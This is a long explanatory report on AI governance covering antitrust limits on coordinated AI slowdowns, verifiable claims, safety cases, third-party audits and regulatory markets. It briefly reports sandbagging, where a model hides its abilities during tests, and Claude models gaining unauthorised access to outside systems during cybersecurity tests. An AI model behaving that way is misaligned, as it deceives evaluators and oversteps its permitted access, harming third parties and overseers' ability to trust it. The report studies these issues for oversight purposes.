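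Much cooperation is nevertheless lawful. Brundage and colleagues note that American authorities accept that competitors can benefit consumers by developing new products together, sharing know-how or saving costs through scale. The authorities weigh these gains against possible harms, such as less competition on price, more uniform products and slower progress. Joint research on a testing method would therefore have a good chance of being allowed. An agreement to hold back new models would be meant to slow progress, which is what Amodei wants but also the harm the authorities would be most likely to find.

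OpenAI's Charter promise raises a similar problem. A company can decide alone to leave a market, because section 1 of the Sherman Act concerns agreements. But OpenAI said it would work out the specifics with the other project, and an agreement between two leading competitors that one would stop competing and help the other would raise serious antitrust concerns.

### How to design a pause

The legal risk to companies depends on the form of the arrangement. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, and Felstead finds that versions with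 stronger commitments carry more legal risk.

| Version | Felstead's view of the legal risk | What it does for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Little, since a rival can change its mind at any time |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate: easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still restricts another's output | More, since an outsider watches everyone |
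| The labs sign an agreement with one another | High: a court may treat it as a limit on output and condemn it *per se* | Most, if it includes checks and penalties |

Under the 2019 analysis, firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all make cooperation more attractive by raising trust or lowering the reward for cheating. But a plaintiff would also use them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

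The prospect of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if the companies would win. A company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. In the Stag Hunt example, suppose this risk lowers the average value of mutual cooperation to each company from 8 to 7. The trust threshold then rises from two-thirds to four-fifths. If the reduction is 2, even a company certain that its rival will cooperate gains no more from cooperating than from cheating.

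Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the dangers are catastrophic and mostly fall on people who are not party to any sale, a harm that Askell and colleagues emphasised. Relying on that leniency would be a gamble, and he doubts that a company's lawyers would recommend it.

### The first lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want treble damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. The alleged victims include people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

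Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes an unusual complaint that relies on press reports and the executives' own statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

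The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they hardly need to, because sincerity about safety was no defence in *Professional Engineers*. Proving an agreement will be harder. Companies do not break section 1 by acting alike, each for its own reasons, and executives who say they favour a slower pace have not necessarily promised each other anything. Work on safety may also have nothing to do with the speed of development. If the court lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which could contain the evidence of an agreement that the public statements lack.

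The suit makes public statements of shared concern legally riskier, though they were among the easiest of the 2019 paper's recommendations to follow. Chief executives now have to consider how such a statement would look in a legal complaint.

### Guidelines that came and went

American companies had official advice on cooperating with competitors for 24 years, beginning in 2000. That year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce antitrust law, issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, their first joint guidelines on a broad range of agreements between competitors. The guidelines described two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally object. One covered collaborations in general and, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, applied if the participants together had no more than 20% of the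 market. The other covered joint research and development if at least three independent rivals outside the collaboration were capable of comparable research.

Neither zone would have helped the leading AI companies much. Anthropic's share of business spending on language models is about double the 20% limit, so almost any collaboration it joined would exceed it unless a court defined the market much more broadly. The research zone applied only if serious competitors stayed outside the collaboration, but a coordinated slowdown works only if they all join. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal *per se*. The guidelines were still useful because they explained how the agencies would weigh benefits against harms.

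The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the FTC vote was 3–2. Officials said the guidelines ignored newer technologies, including AI and software that sets prices, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. They advised companies to read the law and past cases instead.

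After the change of administration, the Justice Department and the FTC began to reconsider, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover, with comments due by 24 April. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said his predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". Their questions covered information sharing and pricing software but not AI safety, although Felstead reports that several respondents raised it. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement had appeared by mid-November.

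### Exemption, guidance or a law?

By October, without waiting for the guidelines, companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, Law360 reported. Amodei's essay called only for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and for permission to agree on limits at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership.

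Asking for both is less contradictory than Ferguson suggests. Each company may want the government to make a rule that binds its rivals, and want permission to agree on one with them if the government fails to act. But a general exemption would also protect companies that agreed to slow down for profit, and outsiders would struggle to tell them from companies that did so for safety.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the European Union's top competition official sees competition as a protection against the dangers of AI, but also worries about the need to regulate AI companies. Customers who dislike one company's conduct can leave only if it has competitors. The 2019 argument is compatible with this, and the two views differ on whether competition alone would produce enough safety. At the same event, a senior American official said enforcers needed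 to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities deserved special protection. Nearly all opposed an exemption by Congress, and the most common view was that official guidance would be useful. The Chamber does not say how many experts replied, so the responses illustrate the arguments experts make but don't measure opinion across the field.

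Several respondents thought companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it would challenge a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. A company would then know the federal enforcers' position before acting, but private plaintiffs and the states could still sue. One expert said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected that if officials accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, other worthy causes would soon follow. This expert preferred guidance to a statute because officials can amend it more easily as the technology changes.

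Others think that current law leaves more room than companies claim. Miller, a lawyer in private practice, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer varying degrees of protection and oversight for joint safety work. One of the Chamber's experts suggested that the companies work through a standard-setting organisation. This might suit common tests or reporting formats, which resemble technical standards in other industries, but a cap on the pace of progress would be harder to present as a technical standard.

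Felstead wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. In an earlier Lawfare article, he proposed that they judge all good-faith safety research under that rule and that Congress create safe harbours for it. Such guidance would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or judges. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to overcome the precedent set by *Professional Engineers*.

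Legislation would avoid the problem. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop when their systems crossed certain capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. One of the Chamber's experts, who is more sceptical, argues that the government should regulate the major developers in advance because they have shown that their incentives do not favour safety. Amodei's November proposals also rely on Congress. A binding rule would lower the reward for defecting without requiring companies to trust or even talk to one another, and Gan's model suggests it would achieve much more than restraint by a single lab. But legislators would have to define the thresholds, and inspectors would need a way to tell whether a company had crossed one.

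## What makes a claim about AI verifiable?

A verifiable claim has to be precise enough to be falsified. Brundage and colleagues give examples of developers' promises that vary widely in how easily they can be checked. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" is fairly easy to check, because an auditor can compare the protocols with the company's records. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is almost impossible to check, because people disagree about what those interests are. A promise to report every harm a company's systems cause falls in between, because one unreported harm would refute it but no search could prove that there were none.

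Most ethics principles, like a promise to serve society's interests, bind nobody, and companies that agree on the words may disagree about what they require. Brundage and colleagues still find principles useful, because a company that publishes one concedes that others may judge it by that standard. A code of conduct is better because it lists concrete behaviour, so outsiders can more easily catch a company breaking it. For example, an auditor can test "we delete recordings after 30 days" more easily than "we respect privacy".

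Computer scientists often use "verify" in a stricter sense. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, given certain assumptions. It can rule out failures that tests might miss, but in 2020 it worked poorly for neural networks. Proofs that a network would resist deliberately misleading inputs covered only a limited range of inputs, and exact proofs required too much computation for all but the smallest tasks. Many important properties, such as whether medical advice is dangerous, also have no agreed mathematical definition. Brundage and colleagues therefore mostly discuss claims that evidence can support without proving.

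"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" also uses "trust" narrowly. One party trusts another's claims when evidence about their accuracy gives it confidence in them, and a trustworthy developer routinely supplies enough evidence for that confidence. This definition leaves out a developer's values, whether it consults the people its systems affect, and whether those people can get redress. A company could tell the truth about everything and still build something harmful. The glossary also paraphrases a broader definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, in which trusting people means thinking they are likely enough to act well that one would consider cooperating with them. This is very close to the trust threshold in the 2019 paper.

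### Why it matters whether anyone can check

Brundage and colleagues give three reasons for wanting verifiable claims. People affected by AI, and the officials and campaigners who represent them, deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Users and policymakers can demand higher standards once they can see who meets them. A lack of verifiable claims could also start or worsen a race to the bottom on safety, privacy and fairness.

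Evidence about a company's safety practices affects a race according to how well it separates careful companies from careless ones. In the Stag Hunt example, a company should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Suppose it starts at 60%, and the rival then passes an outside audit. If 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones pass such audits, the probability rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, and the company should cooperate. If 80% of careless companies pass, the probability rises only to 63% and the company should still defect, so a lenient audit may do little to stop a race even if it reassures the public.

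### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers who build dangerous systems had to justify safety claims long before AI companies did. In industries such as nuclear power, aviation and defence, they write assurance cases, which set out the evidence for a claim and explain why it is sufficient. An assurance case for the claim that a system is safe is called a safety case. Some regulators refuse to certify a system until the case convinces them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

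Brundage and colleagues recommend a widely used structure called Claims, Arguments, Evidence:

- A claim is an assertion about a system or part of it. Engineers usually break a large claim into smaller subclaims, and any claim they leave unjustified is an assumption.
- Evidence is what supports a claim, such as test results, the system's design, records of its development, past experience or a formal proof.
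- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative, and new evidence can defeat it.

Suppose a company claims that its medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. Its evidence is a test in which graders read 30,000 independent answers and found no dangerous ones.

If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of 30,000 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is just under 5% when p is 1 in 10,000 and lower when p is higher, so a chatbot that did not meet the claim would have had less than a 5% chance of giving no dangerous answers. Statisticians call 1 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When a test finds no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, here 3/30,000.

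The company has barely enough evidence to support its claim. A single dangerous answer would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the company would need about 47,400 answers in total, with no further failures, to support the claim again. The calculation also depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are independent | The test has only 300 questions, each reworded 100 times, and all versions of a question pass or fail together | The upper bound rises to 1 in 100 |
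| The test questions resemble real ones | A tenth of real questions are of kinds the test left out, and 1% of the answers to them are dangerous | The true rate is at least 1 in 1,000 |
| The graders spot every dangerous answer | They miss half of them | The upper bound doubles to 1 in 5,000 |
| The company released the model it tested | It updated the model after the test | The test does not establish a rate for the new version |
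| The company reported every test | It tested 20 versions, each with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, and published only the best result | There was a 64% chance that at least one version would pass |

A larger test would fix none of these problems. The company would have to justify each assumption separately, for example by comparing the test questions with real ones or by having doctors check the graders' work.

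Even a well-supported failure rate does not settle whether the chatbot is safe enough. At a million answers a day, a rate just below 1 in 10,000 still means almost 100 dangerous answers daily. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes the Safety Integrity Levels that engineers use to specify how reliable a safety measure must be. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is on the boundary between the two strictest levels. The strictest level extends to 1 in 100,000, and supporting that rate would take about 300,000 answers without a failure. The comparison is loose because the levels rate protections against a hazard, and the chatbot is itself the hazard.

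### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier developers have adopted the term "safety case" for arguments about catastrophic risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, describes how companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The companies promise to test whether models are approaching those thresholds and to strengthen safeguards if so. A developer can use a safety case to explain why the test results and safeguards justify releasing a model. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their policies, and that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made them a research priority in 2024.

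*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument: inability (the system cannot cause the harm), control (it could, but safeguards would prevent it), and trustworthiness (it could, but will not). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument that breaks a claim about catastrophic risk into several "red lines" and offers evidence that the model has not crossed any of them. The sketch is only an illustration and might not be sufficient even for near-term systems. AISI researchers developed a more detailed version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024).

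The strength of an inability argument depends on how thoroughly testers try to find out what the model can do. Testers usually limit how much compute an AI agent may use, and AISI showed in 2026 that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. A model could therefore stay below a danger threshold only because testers gave it too little compute. AISI, which has tested more than 30 advanced models, is also trying to detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Inability arguments will no longer hold once models can cause the harm. Developers will then need control or trustworthiness arguments, and it is harder to show that a capable system will never misbehave than to show that a weak one cannot.

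*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) reported that no AI company had yet published a comprehensive safety case. It acknowledged that safety cases might not provide enough confidence quickly enough, and that companies might then ignore their commitments to produce them.

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. Developers tend to write safety cases after building a model, to justify releasing it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case during design and update it until they retire the system. They judge an aircraft's safety by the choices they made throughout its development as well as by its test results. An AI company could likewise document how it chose training methods that limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or what risks it considered before trying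 a new design.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that the cyberattack template gives evidence but no argument for one claim, that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, so a reader cannot tell why the evidence is sufficient. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that only rubber-stamp decisions already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases could have this problem, although they consider the tests rigorous and want to keep them. Their criticism fits the 2020 framework well, since Brundage and colleagues counted design and development records as evidence alongside tests.

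### How the authors chose ten mechanisms

The 2020 report grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, for which Brundage and colleagues list 35 participants from universities, industry laboratories and civil society. A staff member of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other groups concerned with AI, helped host the workshop, according to the Partnership's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* (2020). Specialists then drafted the parts they knew best, and the lead authors revised them.

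The report was originally about trust in AI development as a whole. Outside reviewers' comments persuaded the authors to narrow it to verifiable claims, to "stay in our lane". Reviewers checked particular parts for accuracy, but the full report was not formally peer reviewed.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges that fewer than a third of the participants in its workshop were women, none were trans or non-binary, and people of colour, especially women of colour, were underrepresented. It also says the workshop should have included more people with disabilities, more people from low-income communities, and a wider range of countries, politics, philosophies and religions. These gaps matter because the participants helped decide which claims deserved attention, and people harmed by AI systems might have chosen others.

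*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* selects ten mechanisms that its authors knew well and for which the workshop had identified useful next steps. Each addresses a barrier they saw in 2020. The authors were unsure which claims were most important to verify, and the ten mechanisms are not a ranking of the best ways to check AI.

| Mechanism | Barrier to checking claims |
|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Outsiders cannot see how a company develops AI, and the company may have good reasons to keep some information private |
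| Red teaming | Developers struggle to foresee unknown flaws and misuse, and existing methods of looking for them do not suit AI well enough |
| Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have too little incentive to look for problems and no formal way to report them |
| Incident sharing | A company that reveals its failures bears the cost alone, so others seldom hear about them |
| Audit trails | Developers do not keep traceable records of how they designed, built and ran a system |
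| Interpretability | AI systems make predictions without showing how, and researchers disagree about what interpretability means |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | New techniques lack common standards, and typical developers lack the skills to use them |
| Secure hardware | Ordinary processors can isolate sensitive data and models, but specialised AI chips lack this protection |
| Precise compute measurement | Developers have no standard way to count the compute they use, so outsiders cannot easily check or compare their figures |
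| Compute for academia | University researchers lack the computing power to test claims about large systems |

A company would often need several mechanisms to support one claim. In the chatbot example, an audit trail could reveal the 19 unpublished tests, a bounty could encourage outsiders to look for dangerous answers that the company's questions missed, and an independent auditor could repeat the test with different graders.

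### What checking cannot do

Brundage and colleagues concede that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about. A chatbot's failure rate, for example, does not show whether it makes patients healthier or discourages them from seeing a doctor. Commenting on the 2020 report, the newsletter Dynamically Typed doubted that anyone could define sensible standards for audit trails across all of AI, because self-driving cars and social media moderation raise different problems.

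Khlaaf and West argue that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without specifying its use. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, and a model's risks similarly depend on where people use it. This is a bigger problem for today's frontier models, which people use for a wide range of tasks, than for most systems considered in the 2020 paper. A company could still make separate safety claims about medical advice, cyberattacks and other uses, but it could not list every use in advance.

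People may also never check the claims they could check. Consumers who care about privacy often choose a convenient product anyway, and Brundage and colleagues think the burden of demanding evidence should not fall on them. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that the public cannot play this role, because most people are subject to AI without choosing or noticing it and nobody could assess every system that affects them. They think public trust depends on seeing institutions enforce rules, so AI needs effective regulators and documentation that outside auditors can examine. The 2020 comparison with air travel supports their argument, since passengers do not read an aircraft's safety case.

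A company may also ignore proof that its claim is false. Brundage and colleagues note that marginalised communities often suffer the most from AI and lack the political power to resist it. They conclude that regulation must both make developers provide evidence and restrict AI where there are too few safeguards. Partnership on AI likewise said the mechanisms were insufficient without formal regulation.

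Another objection is that companies helped write their own tests. Sixteen of the 59 authors listed OpenAI, Google or Intel as an affiliation, and three of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI for at least part of the project. Companies have since gained more influence by setting their own risk thresholds. One of the strongest critics is Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote the 2020 report and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* identifies her as a former OpenAI safety engineer.

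Khlaaf and West base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and the public's representatives should decide which ones to accept. He proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. A safety case then shows that a system meets a threshold. Khlaaf and West criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case to set the target itself. They think this use of established terms makes companies appear to meet engineering standards they have not met.

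According to The Intercept, AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon included forecasting the dangers of their own future products. The AI Now Institute quotes Khlaaf telling The Intercept in September 2026 that letting companies report their own products' risks is a conflict of interest.

This is a strong objection to companies choosing their own thresholds, but not to verifiable claims in general. In the chatbot example, the company could run the test while a medical regulator chose the graders and decided whether 1 in 10,000 was good enough. Where no regulator has set a threshold, a precise one from the company is still better than a vague promise, because critics can show that the company missed it or argue that it is too lax.

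### Checking weapons

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues apply the same reasoning to military AI. If a state cannot tell whether its rivals are secretly developing a forbidden weapon, it may assume that they are and develop one too. Past efforts to limit weapons have a mixed record. Rules on submarines, poison gas and weapons dropped from the air, agreed around the turn of the twentieth century, failed in wartime. Later treaties restricted chemical and biological weapons, land mines and blinding lasers, and states have shown restraint over neutron bombs without any formal agreement. Even successful bans are sometimes broken, as when Syria's government used chemical weapons against civilians and suffered few consequences.

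Since 2014, states at the United Nations have discussed banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Opponents of a ban often argue that if their country does not build such weapons, others will. This is the collective action problem from the 2019 paper, with governments in place of companies. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a general ban on military AI could work, because the technology has too many uses. They think states might agree to ban specific applications if each state had a reason to accept the limits and could check that the others were obeying them.

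"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) suggests that computer chips might make claims about AI easier to verify. Code, data and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track, and each can do only a limited number of calculations per second. The paper stresses that this idea is exploratory. Counting chips would show how much computing a state could do, but not whether it was using them to develop weapons.

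### The 2021 follow-up in *Science*

Twelve of the authors published a shorter version, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), in *Science* in December 2021. It kept seven of the ten mechanisms and left out the three concerning hardware, without explaining why. Red teaming, audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning help developers improve their own practices. Audits, bounties and incident sharing encourage outsiders to evaluate developers and tell the public what they find.

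The article distinguishes trust in things, which requires only competence and reliability, from trust in people, which also requires good motives and integrity. Avin and colleagues say their mechanisms mostly do not address motives. An audit can establish that a company kept its promises last year, but a company with bad motives may behave differently when nobody is checking.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also describes incident sharing as a classic collective action problem, citing *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company that reports its failures damages its own reputation and cannot be sure that its competitors will report theirs. Regulators could solve this by making every company report. Until they do, the 2020 paper suggests that companies report anonymously through a trusted third party.

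Avin and colleagues emphasized consequences more than the 2020 report had. Audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and companies that fail face consequences. The European Commission had proposed an AI law earlier in 2021 that included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors. Such a law could impose penalties, which the 2020 report's ten recommendations to developers, researchers and funders could not.

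## Can outside auditors check what developers say?

Developers often have good reasons for secrecy, but a company can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. Brundage and colleagues proposed third-party audits to address this problem. An independent auditor gets privileged, secure access to private information, checks whether the company's claims are accurate, and reports its conclusions publicly.

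When an outside auditor checks a developer's claims, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. This is an improvement only if the auditor has less reason to mislead people and has enough access to find out the truth. Most disputes about AI auditing since 2020 concern the auditor's independence or access.

In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a structured check on whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations or norms. Company finances and air travel already have audits. An AI auditor could examine how well a system protects privacy, how thoroughly the company tested it, or where the company got its data and labour. The report calls auditing a "meta-mechanism" because it could also assess other safety work, such as how well a developer searched for flaws.

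### Who should audit, and who should pay?

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms that auditing could take. A government could empower an independent body to police and punish companies, or several government agencies could do all the auditing themselves. Private expert organisations could also do the work, or companies could audit themselves and publish some of the results. A private auditor without government backing can expose a problem but cannot fine anyone, and a company that audits itself chooses which results the public sees.

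The 2020 report mentions that the audited companies, the largest companies in the industry or taxpayers could pay for audits, but it doesn't choose among them. If the audited company pays, it can hire a more agreeable auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues note that in financial accounting, companies prefer auditors with a good reputation, which gives auditors a reason to be honest. But concern for its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

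A government could license auditors after standard training. Brundage and colleagues doubted that one licence could cover all of AI, because its methods and uses vary so much. They suggested that licences might work better for narrow specialities, such as adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a system fail.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed a task force on outside audits. It would bring together developers, campaigners, officials and others to choose which uses of AI to audit first, find ways to protect intellectual property, and balance common standards against the need to keep up with the technology. The paper did not call on any company to submit to an audit, and it presented private audits as a complement to government regulation.

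### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors can check only what somebody recorded. After a plane crash, investigators read the flight data recorder, which stores several kinds of data every second. Brundage and colleagues wanted similar audit trails for AI in safety-critical uses, covering a system's operation and ideally its design and testing.

Many industries, including nuclear power, require the safety standard IEC 61508. Under it, engineers must be able to trace each safety requirement for the whole system to a software requirement, then to the software's design, and finally to the tests that check it. Suppose a factory robot must stop when someone opens its safety gate. An auditor can follow that requirement to the code that stops the robot, and then to the test showing that it works. If a link is missing, either nobody built the safeguard or nobody tested it.

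Usually nobody can trace a given requirement to the part of a neural network that carries it out, but developers can still log a great deal.

| Stage | What a developer can log | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | What the system is for and which risks the team considered | Whether the team thought about a hazard before building the system |
| Training | Data sources, code changes and records of training runs | Whether the company used data it had promised not to use |
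| Testing | Every test and its result | Whether the company published only its best result |
| Operation | Inputs, outputs and updates | What the system did before an accident |

Brundage and colleagues note that standards bodies would have to weigh completeness against efficiency and decide how hard logs should be to tamper with. One common way to expose tampering is to store a short mathematical fingerprint of each entry in the next one. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the stored copy. If an outsider holds the latest fingerprint, the company cannot rewrite the whole chain undetected. But this protects only what the company logged, so an auditor may never discover a test that nobody recorded.

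Logs also help only if someone reads the right ones. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

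Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. No team of human auditors could read that many records, so auditors will probably need AI to do it. If they use the developer's own model, they will be relying on one of the things they are supposed to check.

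### How a regulatory market would work

The 2020 report mentions one way to pay for audits and connect them to government policy, the "regulatory market". Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed it in a paper first posted in December 2019. As Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, describe it, the market has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
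2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer in the market must buy the services of a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and it can switch.
4. The regulator decides how to achieve the outcome. It can set detailed rules, monitor the developer's data, build its own monitoring technology and collect fines.
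5. The government keeps testing the results. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

For drones with facial recognition, a government might set a limit on the chance that a malicious user gets hold of the software. A private regulator would require drone makers to adopt particular security features, and the government would check the regulator's work by trying to break in.

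Clark and Hadfield wanted a market in regulatory services because they thought governments could not match the industry's money or talent. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. Companies can also use their resources to get around regulation, as when car makers built software that detected emissions tests and adjusted the car's performance to pass them. (Clark and Hadfield blame Volvo, but the article they cite is about Volkswagen.) A market would reward engineers for inventing better ways to catch such tricks. Clark and Hadfield also imagine OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to become a start-up that sells regulatory services.

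### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that regulators who depend on developers for their income could compete by asking less of them. They argue that because every licensed regulator must achieve the same outcome, regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on the level of safety. The government would have to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. They admit that the system would still be only as good as the government's ability and willingness to enforce it.

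Suppose a private regulator can gain $10 million a year in extra business by being lenient, and its licence is worth $100 million. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is more than 10% a year. The government could probably make the risk that high for regulators of self-driving cars, since crashes happen often enough to show which regulators are failing. This would be much harder for rare catastrophes, because a regulator could be lenient with frontier developers for years before anything went wrong, and the first clear evidence of its failure might be the disaster itself. Regulatory markets therefore need the measurements that OpenAI's policy team had asked NIST to develop in 2019.

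How governments reward regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) mathematically models a market in which private regulators compete for AI companies. Paying regulators only when they catch an unsafe company works badly, because companies adapt to how hard regulators are looking, and regulators lose the incentive to invest in better methods. It works better to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money if they miss something they should have caught.

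Another problem is that few companies build frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield warn that if only two or three companies build a type of AI, there may not be enough business to support several competing regulators. Each regulator might then depend on one or two customers it could not risk upsetting.

Similar arrangements have a mixed record. Clark and Hadfield count two as failures. Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay, gave high ratings to risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis. American aviation officials relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Clark and Hadfield are more hopeful about legal services in the United Kingdom, where the government approves several regulators, and about private companies that certify medical devices. Medical devices are a weaker example than they suggest. A German certifier,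 TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP hid the silicone from inspectors, so even a careful certifier can fail if it sees only what the company prepares for it.

### Licensed verifiers in legislation

Clark and Hadfield kept the same basic design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), published when Clark was at Anthropic. For example, a regulator that wanted to oversee AI used in hiring would have to show the government that its methods prevented discrimination.

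The idea reached legislators in 2025. California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Unlike Clark and Hadfield's market, the scheme was voluntary. As an incentive, the original bill would have let developers of certified systems use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

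The legal defence would have rewarded careful companies whatever their rivals did, which the 2019 paper suggests would encourage cooperation. But if a certifier was too lenient with a company, the public would also have lost some of the protection of the courts. Clark and Hadfield's version avoids this problem because regulation is mandatory, so developers do not need a reward for accepting it.

### AVERI's levels of assurance

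After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that he launched in January 2026. Fortune (2026) summarised his argument as saying that AI companies should not "grade their own homework". The Decoder reported that the institute had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. AVERI aims to work out how to make audits effective and universal, and does not sell them itself. Its role is close to that of the task force that Brundage and his co-authors recommended in 2020.

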